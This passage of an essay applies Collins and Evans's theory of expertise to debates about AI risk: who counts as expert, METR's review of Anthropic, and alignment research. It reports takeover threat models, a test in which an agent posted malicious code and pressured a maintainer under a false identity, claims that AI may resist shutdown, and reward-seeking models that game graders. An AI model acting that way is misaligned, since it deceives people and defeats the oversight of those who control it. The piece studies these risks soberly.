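# Contributory, interactional and meta-expertise in debates about AI risk

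## How Collins and Evans classify expertise

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have been developing a classification of expertise since about 2000. It includes contributory expertise, interactional expertise and meta-expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can talk about that work as its practitioners do, whether or not they can do it themselves. Meta-expertise is the ability to judge experts or their claims. Collins and Evans published the first version of the classification in 2002, expanded it into a "periodic table of expertises" in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, and revised it in two papers published online in 2015.

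Collins and Evans wanted to work out who should have a say on the technical side of a public decision. Their own cases concern nuclear fallout, vaccines and aircraft fuel. The same question arises with artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers, safety researchers, officials, reporters and forecasters all make claims about its dangers and regularly deny that the others are qualified to do so.

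### The problem of extension

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, started from a difficulty in their own discipline. On their admittedly rough account, social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s assumed that a good scientific training let a person speak with authority in their own field and often in other people's. From the early 1970s, sociologists studying how scientists settle disputes in practice found that experiment and theory are not enough to settle one, and that people without qualifications sometimes know things that official scientists do not. These findings were useful for challenging closed circles of advisers whom the public no longer trusted. But if scientists have no special access to the truth, and some unqualified people hold relevant knowledge, it is unclear why anyone should be excluded from deciding technical questions. Collins and Evans called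 this the "problem of extension". Their answer, the Third Wave of science studies, was to treat expertise as real and acquired by spending time in a group that has it.

Some colleagues had objected that experts can be identified only in hindsight. Collins and Evans agree that this describes scientific controversies, but they reject it as a guide to policy because governments have to act before scientists settle their disputes.

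Their main example is a study by the sociologist Brian Wynne. In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl reactor contaminated the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, and government scientists came to advise on the sheep. The hill farmers knew a lot about how sheep graze there and where the rainwater goes. The Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant had stood nearby since soon after the Second World War, so they also had long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grass. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans see the farmers and scientists as two small groups of specialists, one with certificates and one without, each with knowledge the other lacked. They disagree with writers who had cited the case as proof that the public possesses scientific expertise. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and speak of "experience-based experts" instead.

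Collins and Evans add a thought experiment to separate the farmers' expertise from their rights as owners. Suppose some London financiers had bought the farms as a weekend retreat just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would now own the sheep and have most of the owners' right to a say, even though they knew nothing about sheep. The farmers would still have all of their expertise after losing their stake.

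In other cases the same reasoning supports including fewer people. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the Board's chairman invited television viewers to conclude that such flasks were safe. Specialists pointed out that the wagon under the flask had no wheels and that the track stopped at the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and worsened the impact, and rails could have pierced the flask. That December two American agencies crashed a Boeing 720 carrying a kerosene meant to reduce fires. The plane burned, and newspapers called the fuel a failure, though the crash was harsher than planned and unburned fuel had at first cooled the flames. In both cases the audience saw everything but could not interpret it. Collins and Evans find these examples reassuring because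 their theory would look like a political preference if it always led to more participation.

Collins and Evans draw the boundary of expertise tightly even among scientists. A core set, the small group whose work settles a disputed question, may have a dozen members. Thousands of their colleagues hold the same degrees but have not done the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theories. Collins and Evans therefore group scientists with everybody else on questions outside the scientists' specialism.

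Collins and Evans require more than experience, however. Long experience of lying in bed doesn't make someone an expert at it, because anyone could do it at once. Astrologers do have a skill that outsiders can't mimic, but Collins and Evans exclude them because they say astrology does not connect with the sciences that bear on the decision. They concede that they have little to say about how to choose the relevant fields in the first place. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme works less well when many specialties contend over one problem.

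### From beer mats to research

The 2007 table begins with the abilities that every adult in a society has, such as speaking its language. Further down, a single row lists five levels of specialist knowledge, from shallowest to deepest. The first is beer-mat knowledge, the kind of facts that help in a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reading summary of the book, gives the example of chess, where someone may know how a bishop moves without being a chess player. The next level, popular understanding, comes from serious journalism and popular books. It is adequate for settled science but unreliable for disputed questions. A reader of a good book on relativity can explain why moving clocks run slow but cannot tell which of this year's results physicists doubt.

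Primary source knowledge comes from reading a field's own papers without contact with the people who write them. Collins uses the case of the physicist Joseph Weber to show why this is not expertise, even though it feels like it. Around 1970, Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that massive bodies give off, caused a long controversy. In 1996 he published a paper that linked those early signals to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016) recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* that he asked specialists about the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that they ignored it. An outsider could not learn this from reading the paper, and in 2015 the program that screens submissions to the main physics preprint server still passed it without trouble.

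The knowledge missing in that case is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it fully into words and learn it by taking part in a group. The two highest levels of expertise, contributory and interactional, depend on it. Contributory expertise is the ordinary sort, such as a physicist's ability to build a detector or a farmer's ability to manage a flock. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's spoken technical language, which takes long contact with its practitioners. Contributory experts have it too, since they learned their craft largely through talk. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) therefore introduced the term "special interactional expert" for someone who has the language but cannot do the work, such as a sports coach who never played. Collins and Evans also describe a "ubiquitous" form, by which men and women, for instance, understand much of each other's lives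 without sharing them.

The line between the two levels is not sharp. Collins and Evans admit that they do not know where to draw it in fields whose work consists of talk or writing, such as literary criticism. Some practitioners explain themselves poorly, so the 2007 table includes a row for two dispositions, interactive ability and reflective ability, that turn a latent command of the language into one that other people can use.

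### Judging experts

The table next lists the meta-expertises, of which there were five in the original version. Two of them require no knowledge of the field. One of these, ubiquitous discrimination, is the everyday social judgment adults use to decide whether a politician or a salesman seems honest. In 2002 Collins and Evans gave it some credit, because most reasonably informed people knew that cold fusion, a supposed source of cheap nuclear energy, had been tried and had failed, while its co-founder Martin Fleischmann, who knew far more of the science, still believed in it. But Collins, Evans and Weinel later called it too unreliable to count as a contribution to a technical question, in *Expertise revisited II* (2016).

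Local discrimination rests on knowledge of the particular people, institution or place. People who lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant distrusted its spokesmen's reassurances because the plant had not been fully open with them before, a judgment that required no knowledge of nuclear physics. Whistle-blowing is the most valuable case, because a worker who knows that somebody has faked the data can get those data thrown out without understanding the science.

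The remaining three require some grasp of the subject. Technical connoisseurship is the ability to judge work in a craft from familiarity with its products, as an architect can tell whether a bathroom has been tiled properly without having laid a tile. Downward discrimination is the ability of someone with a limited understanding to recognise people who understand even less. Collins and colleagues cite a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers. Seeing the mistake takes very little biology, but the skill works only downward, so the same knowledge would not help someone judge a dispute between two geneticists. Referred expertise, the last of the five, is skill from one field applied in another, as when a physicist from another field runs a telescope project. The 2015 revision split this category in two.

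The bottom row lists signs of expertise that anyone can check. Judging by credentials, the most obvious sign, would have excluded the sheep farmers. Judging by track record would also have excluded them, because they were new to public debate. Nobody has a track record in a new field. Collins and Evans prefer experience, meaning whether a person has spent time doing or discussing the activity in question, but grant that it does not guarantee competence.

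### Why talk might be enough

The most contested part of the scheme is the claim that a person can come to understand a practice through conversation alone. Collins got the term "interactional expertise" from his own fieldwork. He had spent decades studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, and Crease (2007), in *Experts*, describes how Collins noticed over lunch one day that he was talking physics with them without difficulty, though he had not studied the subject beyond school. Collins calls this "walking the talk".

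The argument for interactional expertise grew out of a dispute about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that machines could not be intelligent without bodies, because people understand chairs by having bodies that sit. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke with complete fluency. Collins thought each man was half right. A community of lions would have no word for chairs, since lions do not sit on them, so a group's bodies and activities do shape its language. But a single lion cub that could talk would learn to speak about chairs as people do if it grew up among them. A group's language therefore depends on its practices, but one member can learn the language without taking part in them. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle.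 They add that it makes sense only if fluent talk in a field carries more than a stock of statements, including tacit knowledge of what matters, what is plausible and whom to believe.

Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, also points out that a newcomer to gravitational-wave physics learns only one or two of its many trades. Somebody who designs mirror suspensions has never run the data analysis, but coordinates with those who do by talking to them. Peer reviewers and project managers likewise judge work that they have seldom done, and at the high-level committee meetings Collins attended at the US National Science Foundation, people discussed calculations and experiments but did not carry them out. On this argument, an outsider with no trade is not much worse off than an insider with one. The argument is persuasive about how common it is to understand work one hasn't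 done, but weaker on where that ability comes from, because the mirror designer brings years of hands-on physics to the conversation and the sociologist does not. For that reason, the reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* (2008) would rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist.

The strongest version of this idea is the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that, in principle, no test using language alone could tell a contributory expert from someone with maximal interactional expertise. Collins gives the example of a person, blind and in a wheelchair from birth, who spends years in the company of tennis players and comes to understand tennis as well as they do without being able to play it. He and Evans offer the hypothesis as a bold conjecture that may well be false, and they have already narrowed it. Some conditions present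 from birth affect how the brain develops, so the claim may hold only for people whose limitation began somewhat later. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because someone who fails may have had too little exposure, and someone who passes may have learned from more than talk.

The best evidence for interactional expertise comes from imitation games, in which judges question a practitioner and a non-practitioner and try to tell them apart by their answers. Blind people spend their lives among the talk of the sighted, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind. If talk is what matters, the blind should pass as sighted far more often than the reverse. They did, by 86 per cent to 13 per cent. Collins and Evans say they expected the games to show where the hypothesis broke down and were surprised when they did not. The numbers of participants were small, but the contrast is large.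 However, the blind participants had heard the language of the sighted every day of their lives, so the games don't show how much of a technical field an adult can pick up later. The main evidence on that question comes from one man.

### Collins as a physicist

Collins has taken the test twice. The first time, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the paired answers, knowing that Collins was one of the two respondents, and had to say which. Collins reports that seven could not tell and two picked Collins as the physicist.

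Other accounts have misreported this result. Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, wrote that seven of the nine judges chose Collins, one chose the physicist and one could not decide. Seven judges being unable to decide shows that the two sets of answers were equally good, whereas seven choosing the sociologist would suggest something odd about the physicist. Rivelles also described a second panel of eight judges, mostly from the humanities, five of whom identified the real physicist.

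The conditions favoured Collins in some respects. The rules excluded mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers edited out obvious marks of style. Collins and Evans defend these restrictions as a way of isolating technical substance, but an experimenter in the field told the Physics World reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. The result applies at least to what can be discussed in words, which is much of what committees do but only part of what physicists do.

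For the second test, in 2015, B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions, including whether ten times more laser power would improve a detector's sensitivity at every frequency and what astronomers could infer if five years of observation detected nothing. The respondents were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored each answer from one ("does not know") to four ("knows"), for a maximum of 32.

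| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers down the corridor, who scored barely higher than the social scientists. Markers with no knowledge of the field (third column) gave everybody roughly the same score, so all the answers looked equally expert to them. Two physicists from another university, one in optics and one in particle physics, did little better. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other's marks were close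 to random.

Collins gave himself 28, more than he gave the physicists, and went back to see why. He had wrongly thought that the physicists were mistaken on one question, about the reasons for building a detector underground. His own answer, that the main problem was the pull of shifting air on the mirrors, had been correct ten years earlier, when he was at every conference. Researchers had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground matter more, and he had missed the change. He thinks a few conversations would repair gaps like this. He was more worried about losing track of the people. The 104 emails he saved from the first two days after a detection in September 2015 came from 45 senders, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He reckons he would have known about 40 a few years before. Collins and colleagues call the skill he was losing domain-specific discrimination. It is the social knowledge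 that specialists use to decide how seriously to take one another, and the physicists relied on it when they ignored Weber.

This evidence comes from a single subject, Collins, who invented the concept, and a handful of markers. It is still decent evidence that an outsider can reach this level, and equally good evidence of the effort required. Collins took about ten years of intense contact to get there, and his expertise began to decay once he stopped travelling.

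Passing as an expert does not confer authority either. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, director of the American gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, over whether a small prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build the full-size instrument. Collins asked whether the larger machine would run in the same configuration. It would not, and Barish conceded that some new noise might appear. Although the question was a good one, Collins concluded that the decision belonged to Barish, who had to act on the judgement and answer for it.

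Collins and Evans suggest some checks to keep people from claiming interactional expertise merely because they feel strongly about a subject. The first is whether the person could pass an imitation game, or at least imagine passing a fair one, and where they would fail. Others are how long they have spent in conversation with the core specialists, and whether they know which papers those specialists take seriously without needing it explained. The last check is that the definition itself must exclude some people. Parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had caused their child's autism had the largest possible stake and vivid experience, but Collins and Evans insist that neither gave them a technical contribution to make.

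### The 2015 revision

The second of the 2015 papers, by Collins and colleagues, is about who may contribute to a decision and in what way. It relies on a 2002 distinction between two phases of any public decision about technology. In the technical phase people try to establish what is true, and only relevant expertise entitles anyone to take part. In the political phase they decide what to do about it, and every citizen has a right to take part, especially those with a stake in the outcome. The phases are aspects of one problem and need not follow one another in time. Citizens can vote, answer a survey or appoint a lawyer to speak for them, but an expert can be replaced only by someone equally expert, because the work consists in responding to whatever turns up. Politics seeps into science, as sociologists have shown many times, but scientists should keep trying to keep it out.

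In a democracy the final decision belongs to the political phase, and a government may ignore its experts but may not misreport their views. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, declined to distribute antiretroviral drugs on the ground that scientists disagreed about them, although the scientists largely agreed. Collins and colleagues think he should have had to defend the choice as his own. They propose a panel of scientists and social scientists to report how far the experts agree.

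How likely a harm is should be settled in the technical phase of a debate, and how much its severity matters in the political phase, but high stakes make the two phases harder to keep separate. Collins had invented a case that addresses this, in which strong gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, cause cancer. Physicists have good reason to think waves that strong do not exist, and the danger would not be evidence that they do. It would change what a government should do about the small remaining doubt, and perhaps how fully physicists should describe that doubt to ministers.

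The revision adds the term "target expertise" for the set of technical skills that a given decision calls for. Who chooses those skills affects whose knowledge counts. After Chernobyl, the official scientists took their question to be how long radioactive isotopes last and how they behave in soil and vegetation. The farmers had nothing to offer on that question, but they would have been indispensable if it had been about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures. Collins and colleagues treat the choice of target expertise as a technical one for experts to make, though the farmers' case shows that experts can choose wrongly. They distinguish this choice from political framing, in which citizens and governments decide which problems deserve an answer.

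Collins and colleagues now divide referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is technical skill from one field applied in another, and it requires interactional expertise in the second field. A high-energy physicist who moves into gravitational-wave work has it only after learning how the new colleagues talk and think. Referred discrimination is skill at judging experts, gained in one field and used in another. A manager who has spent years among scientists knows that the champion of a method will call it simple and ready to use and say that the rival method cannot work, and knows roughly how much of this to discount. Because this knowledge is about people, the manager can use it in a new field without understanding the subject. Collins and colleagues also mention a third sort of help, from a specialist who solves a set of equations on request. The specialist does not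 need to understand the project, and solving the equations does not qualify them to judge it.

None of this settles who should learn from whom. In the Cumbrian case, Collins and Evans had said the scientists should do the learning or, failing them, a go-between such as Wynne or a Greenpeace scientist. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) generalize this in *Virtual diversity*, arguing that scientists usually cannot bring every group with useful experience into the laboratory, so they should acquire interactional expertise in what those groups know.

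### The people who argue about AI risk

Model builders, the engineers and researchers who design and train AI systems, mostly describe the dangers as faults that better engineering can find and fix, though some of the best known warn of catastrophe. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, tend to say that current methods may fail on much more capable systems and that people could lose control. Red-teamers, who test systems by trying to make them behave badly, usually say that safeguards fail more easily than developers suggest. Policy staff in governments and think tanks argue that the technology is developing faster than the rules. Journalists write most about harms that have already happened to people and about what companies would rather not discuss. Funders of safety work, many of them philanthropists, believe the gravest risks get too little money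 and attention. Forecasters often give catastrophe a lower probability than alignment researchers do. Most members of the public tell pollsters they are worried and would like stricter rules or slower development.

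## The view that the people who build AI systems are the experts on its risks

Model builders have the clearest claim to contributory expertise of anyone who argues about AI risk, because they do the work. The simplest way to apply Collins and Evans's scheme is to leave the technical side of the debate to them and ask everyone else to listen.

The case for treating the people who build AI systems as the experts on their risks begins with how engineers make these systems. They choose the data, the network design and the training procedure for a large model, then run the procedure on thousands of chips. They don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to find out what it does after training. People who do this daily develop a feel, which they would struggle to put into writing, for which strange results come from a bug in the test, which improvements will hold up in a larger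 model, and which alarming answers go away when somebody rewords the question. Collins found the same kind of tacit knowledge among gravitational-wave physicists, and nobody gets it from reading papers alone.

Secrecy makes the gap between insiders and outsiders wider in AI than it was in physics. The gravitational-wave physicists let Collins sit in on their meetings for years, whereas AI companies compete with one another and publish selectively. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used unpublished internal data to show that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's engineers were by then shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025, which no outsider could have worked out. Ajeya Cotra sees both sides of this divide through her work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In *Evidence about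 risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that scientists outside the companies struggle to take part in discussions of safety standards because they know so much less than the staff.

If the argument is right, the core set on AI risk consists of the people who train and study the largest models at a few companies. It would exclude journalists and officials, who have only borrowed words such as "alignment" from these people. It would also exclude most university researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, because few of them have trained a model that large. Collins and Evans draw the line just as narrowly in physics.

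### Famous outsiders, 2014 to 2018

For several years the public debate looked much as people who hold this view would have feared. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology then at the University of Edinburgh, documented it in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the most direct application of research on expertise to AI risk. Galanos compiled a chronology of prominent people's warnings between 2014 and 2018 that AI threatened human existence, and traced the warnings' influence from the press into policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US.

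Galanos calls these people "expanding experts". They had undisputed standing in their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. The best known were the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says such figures have little or no knowledge of AI programming. In Collins and Evans's terms, they were claiming technical referred expertise without the interactional expertise in AI that it requires.

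The warnings reached governments through newspapers and popular science. Reporters covered them because of who had issued them, and by 2017 both the European Parliament and a House of Commons committee had taken up the future of AI. Academics studied the risks at new research institutes. Galanos (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded one such institute and had ties to three more, and that Hawking warned of a catastrophic future at the opening of one of the four. The people who wrote and tested the software were largely absent from these discussions, and Galanos recommended that governments bring them into policymaking.

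The study is about the warnings' influence and does not assess whether they were correct. A chronology can show that officials echoed Hawking and Musk, but not what those officials would have written otherwise. Specialists also had some part in the warnings. Hawking's best-known early warning, a newspaper article of May 2014, had four authors, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook.

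Between 2017 and 2019, Galanos interviewed 25 people in the UK who worked directly on AI. They agreed on little except that they disagreed about what AI is and whether anyone could define it. Some blamed influential non-specialists for a public idea of AI that didn't match their own experience. They worried that hype would harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. But many also admitted that they had to exaggerate a little themselves to win funding. Galanos concluded that AI researchers are influenced by hype and also help to produce it.

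These interviews weaken the remedy in the 2019 article, which was to involve specialists. Specialists would have understood the technology, but they also had their own reasons to shade what they said about its future. The choice of specialists would have mattered too. In the later talk, Galanos describes a split between researchers in symbolic AI, who program explicit rules and representations, and researchers in neural networks, which learn from examples. The symbolic camp remembered earlier collapses in funding, dismissed neural networks as advanced statistics, and often criticised talk of existential risk. Nearly all the systems that people now worry about are built on neural networks, so a government that had consulted eminent AI experts in 2015 could easily have picked specialists in the wrong technology.

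### Builders who warn and builders who scoff

Insiders have been raising the alarm about AI since 2023, so the complaint that it comes from outsiders is out of date. In May of that year Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Later that month he and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. According to Galanos, Hinton's new role as a commentator on existential risk is part of the process by which neural networks became synonymous with AI in the press and in European regulation.

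Hinton's case is mostly about control. At the Hinton Lectures, a public series he hosted in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his colleagues had assumed throughout his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks such systems are closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to control them. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he argued that an intelligent system need not want what people want, and that training it to give answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. He compared human supervision of a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

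The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers that made modern chatbots possible. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems with goals of their own would be in control and a US president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later he told an interviewer the risk over the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. The two figures are compatible because he places much of the risk beyond the next year and the first figure assumes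 that nobody slows down.

Much of Christiano's reasoning concerned the speed of research. He believes AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than people had made in the previous decade (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning, which is similar to mathematics but messier and more dependent on computing power. He expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development too hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. To show why that worries him, he described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a software project and used a false identity to pressure the maintainer.

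Bengio has argued since 2023 that a system trained to pursue goals in the world may learn to resist being switched off, because staying on helps with almost any goal. He would rather build systems that explain and predict without acting on goals of their own.

Other builders have rejected all of this. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous". Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the network design behind today's language models and now runs the AI company Cohere, thought the discussion was "an absurd use of our time". LeCun argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by refining the design over many years, and that language models are a long way from human intelligence. Results like October's in mathematics make the claim about language models harder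 to defend in any broad form, but they have no bearing on whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same body of work, yet they disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. If skill at building neural networks were enough to answer that question, we would expect them to agree more closely.

A defender of the builders' view could reasonably reply that core sets often quarrel, as gravitational-wave physicists did over Weber for years. They could also question whether these three still belong to the core set. Hinton has left industry and Bengio works at a university, so neither trains the largest current models, and Collins's knowledge of detectors began to go out of date once he stopped going to conferences. Applied strictly, the view would disqualify the builders whose warnings have reached the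 most people. But the physicists could build more detectors and look again. Cotra writes that the science of losing control of AI is "nascent", to put it generously, with no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine its overseers. Companies report scores on tests of alignment, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. No group's work can settle the question yet, so strictly speaking it has no core set.

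### What the question calls for

Collins and colleagues would first ask what the target expertise is. The danger Christiano describes involves several technical questions. Model builders are strong on how training shapes what a model aims at and how fast models will improve, though surveys have found many machine learning researchers unfamiliar with basic ideas from safety research. They need help from specialists in computer security and defence to judge whether a model with given abilities could get past a company's security or overpower a state. They have no special standing on how quickly governments would notice and respond.

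Hinton's lecture mixes claims within his expertise with claims outside it. His point about training on human ratings draws on his knowledge of how the method works. He also said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. That may be true, but a career in neural networks does not qualify anyone to judge it.

Daily practice can even mislead people about their own work. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own software projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The developers did not train models, and the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but the result is still a reason not to treat practitioners' impressions of their work as measurements. METR (2026)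 reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

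Builders' knowledge is still essential, because an assessment of takeover risk that is wrong about how AI systems are trained will probably be wrong about the rest as well. But the government scientists in Cumbria were essential too, and they still needed the farmers' knowledge.

### Whom the staff work for

Company staff have money at stake. Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than employees from faster AI development. Anthropic accepts that a financial stake can compromise other people's judgment, since its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

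People with a stake in AI can still be experts on its risks, but their stake gives listeners a reason to discount what they say, and it is hard to tell whether they are understating or overstating the danger. Employees who profit from speed have a motive to understate it. But calling AI enormously dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and Galanos's interviewees said openly that big promises bring in money.

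Statements about AI risk deserve some extra weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Hinton gave up a job at Google before he spoke. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation behind OpenAI and on the company's safety committee, yet he wants the companies to pause work on better training methods, which he thinks thieves could easily steal, Constantin reports. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share that view. LeCun and Gomez, by contrast, said what suited their employers, though that doesn't make them wrong. Christiano also has interests on the other side, as the head of a nonprofit for alignment research, which matters more if the danger is large. Statements against interest are too few to settle the question, and they come from the people most willing to speak out.

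### A core set behind company walls

Outsiders can in principle follow an ordinary scientific controversy because the core set publishes its work. Much of the relevant work on large models now happens inside companies that don't publish it. Anthropic says it withholds information because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its conclusions.

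The first major result came in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, taking no payment apart from free use of its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys and internal data on performance, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR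 analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

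Scientists outside Anthropic have the skill to interpret the evidence but cannot see it, the reverse of the 1984 train crash, in which television viewers saw everything but lacked the skill to interpret it. This would matter less if the hidden evidence were unambiguous, but METR writes that much of it had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Outside specialists would most want to check that kind of judgement.

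In one case already, readers of the public version got a firmer answer than the company had. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. There it put its central estimate just under 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered a figure above 2 plausible. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for early warning.

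These reviews count against the idea that only builders can judge. METR's staff had not built Claude, yet once they could see the evidence, they found weaknesses in the company's reasoning and reached a somewhat different view of the same numbers. Part of the builders' apparent advantage in skill is therefore better access to evidence. But METR's staff run experiments on AI models for a living and are much closer to the builders in expertise than a reporter or a civil servant is, so this episode is no evidence that eleven weeks inside a company would enable people without that background to do the same.

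The access also depends on the company's consent. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. METR expected better terms in future, and by November it had a right to disclose redactions, though readers saw less of the evidence.

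Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views, partly so that outsiders could tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra thought METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had come close to that standard. The November assessment could not meet it, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust METR. If Anthropic gave a second team the same access and kept the two teams apart, comparing their conclusions would show how much of the verdict came from the evidence and how much from METR's judgement.

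## The view that alignment researchers have an expertise of their own

METR's staff could find faults in Anthropic's risk report because they study AI models for a living, although they had not built the model it covered. Many people who work on AI safety go further and regard the dangers of AI as a separate subject with its own practitioners, concepts and skills. They think someone can be very good at building models without having learned this subject.

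Ordinary training in machine learning teaches people to judge a model by its score on data it has not seen before. Alignment researchers worry about models that score well for the wrong reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives two well-known examples. A game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin learned to run right, where the coin always was, instead of looking for it. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

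The usual remedy is to add training examples in which the shortcut and the real aim lead to different behaviour, such as levels with the coin on the left. Højmark and colleagues explain why this may not work on a "reward-seeker", a model that works out which answers its automated grader will score highly and aims to produce those. If it predicts the scoring correctly, it will also do well on the new examples, so further training will not push it to change, and its scores will look the same as those of a model that does what its developers intend.

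The people who set the rewards can also make mistakes. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that a reward function, the rule that assigns the scores, often mixes what people want with the steps they believe lead to it. For example, someone who wants a clean house might give a robot points for picking up the vacuum cleaner, and the robot might then pick it up repeatedly instead of cleaning.

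If problems like these are the core of the danger, decisions about it require knowledge of alignment research as well as skill at training models. Someone who builds models but has never studied these problems would lack relevant knowledge, like the government scientists in Cumbria who understood radioactive isotopes but not sheep farming.

### How many people work on it

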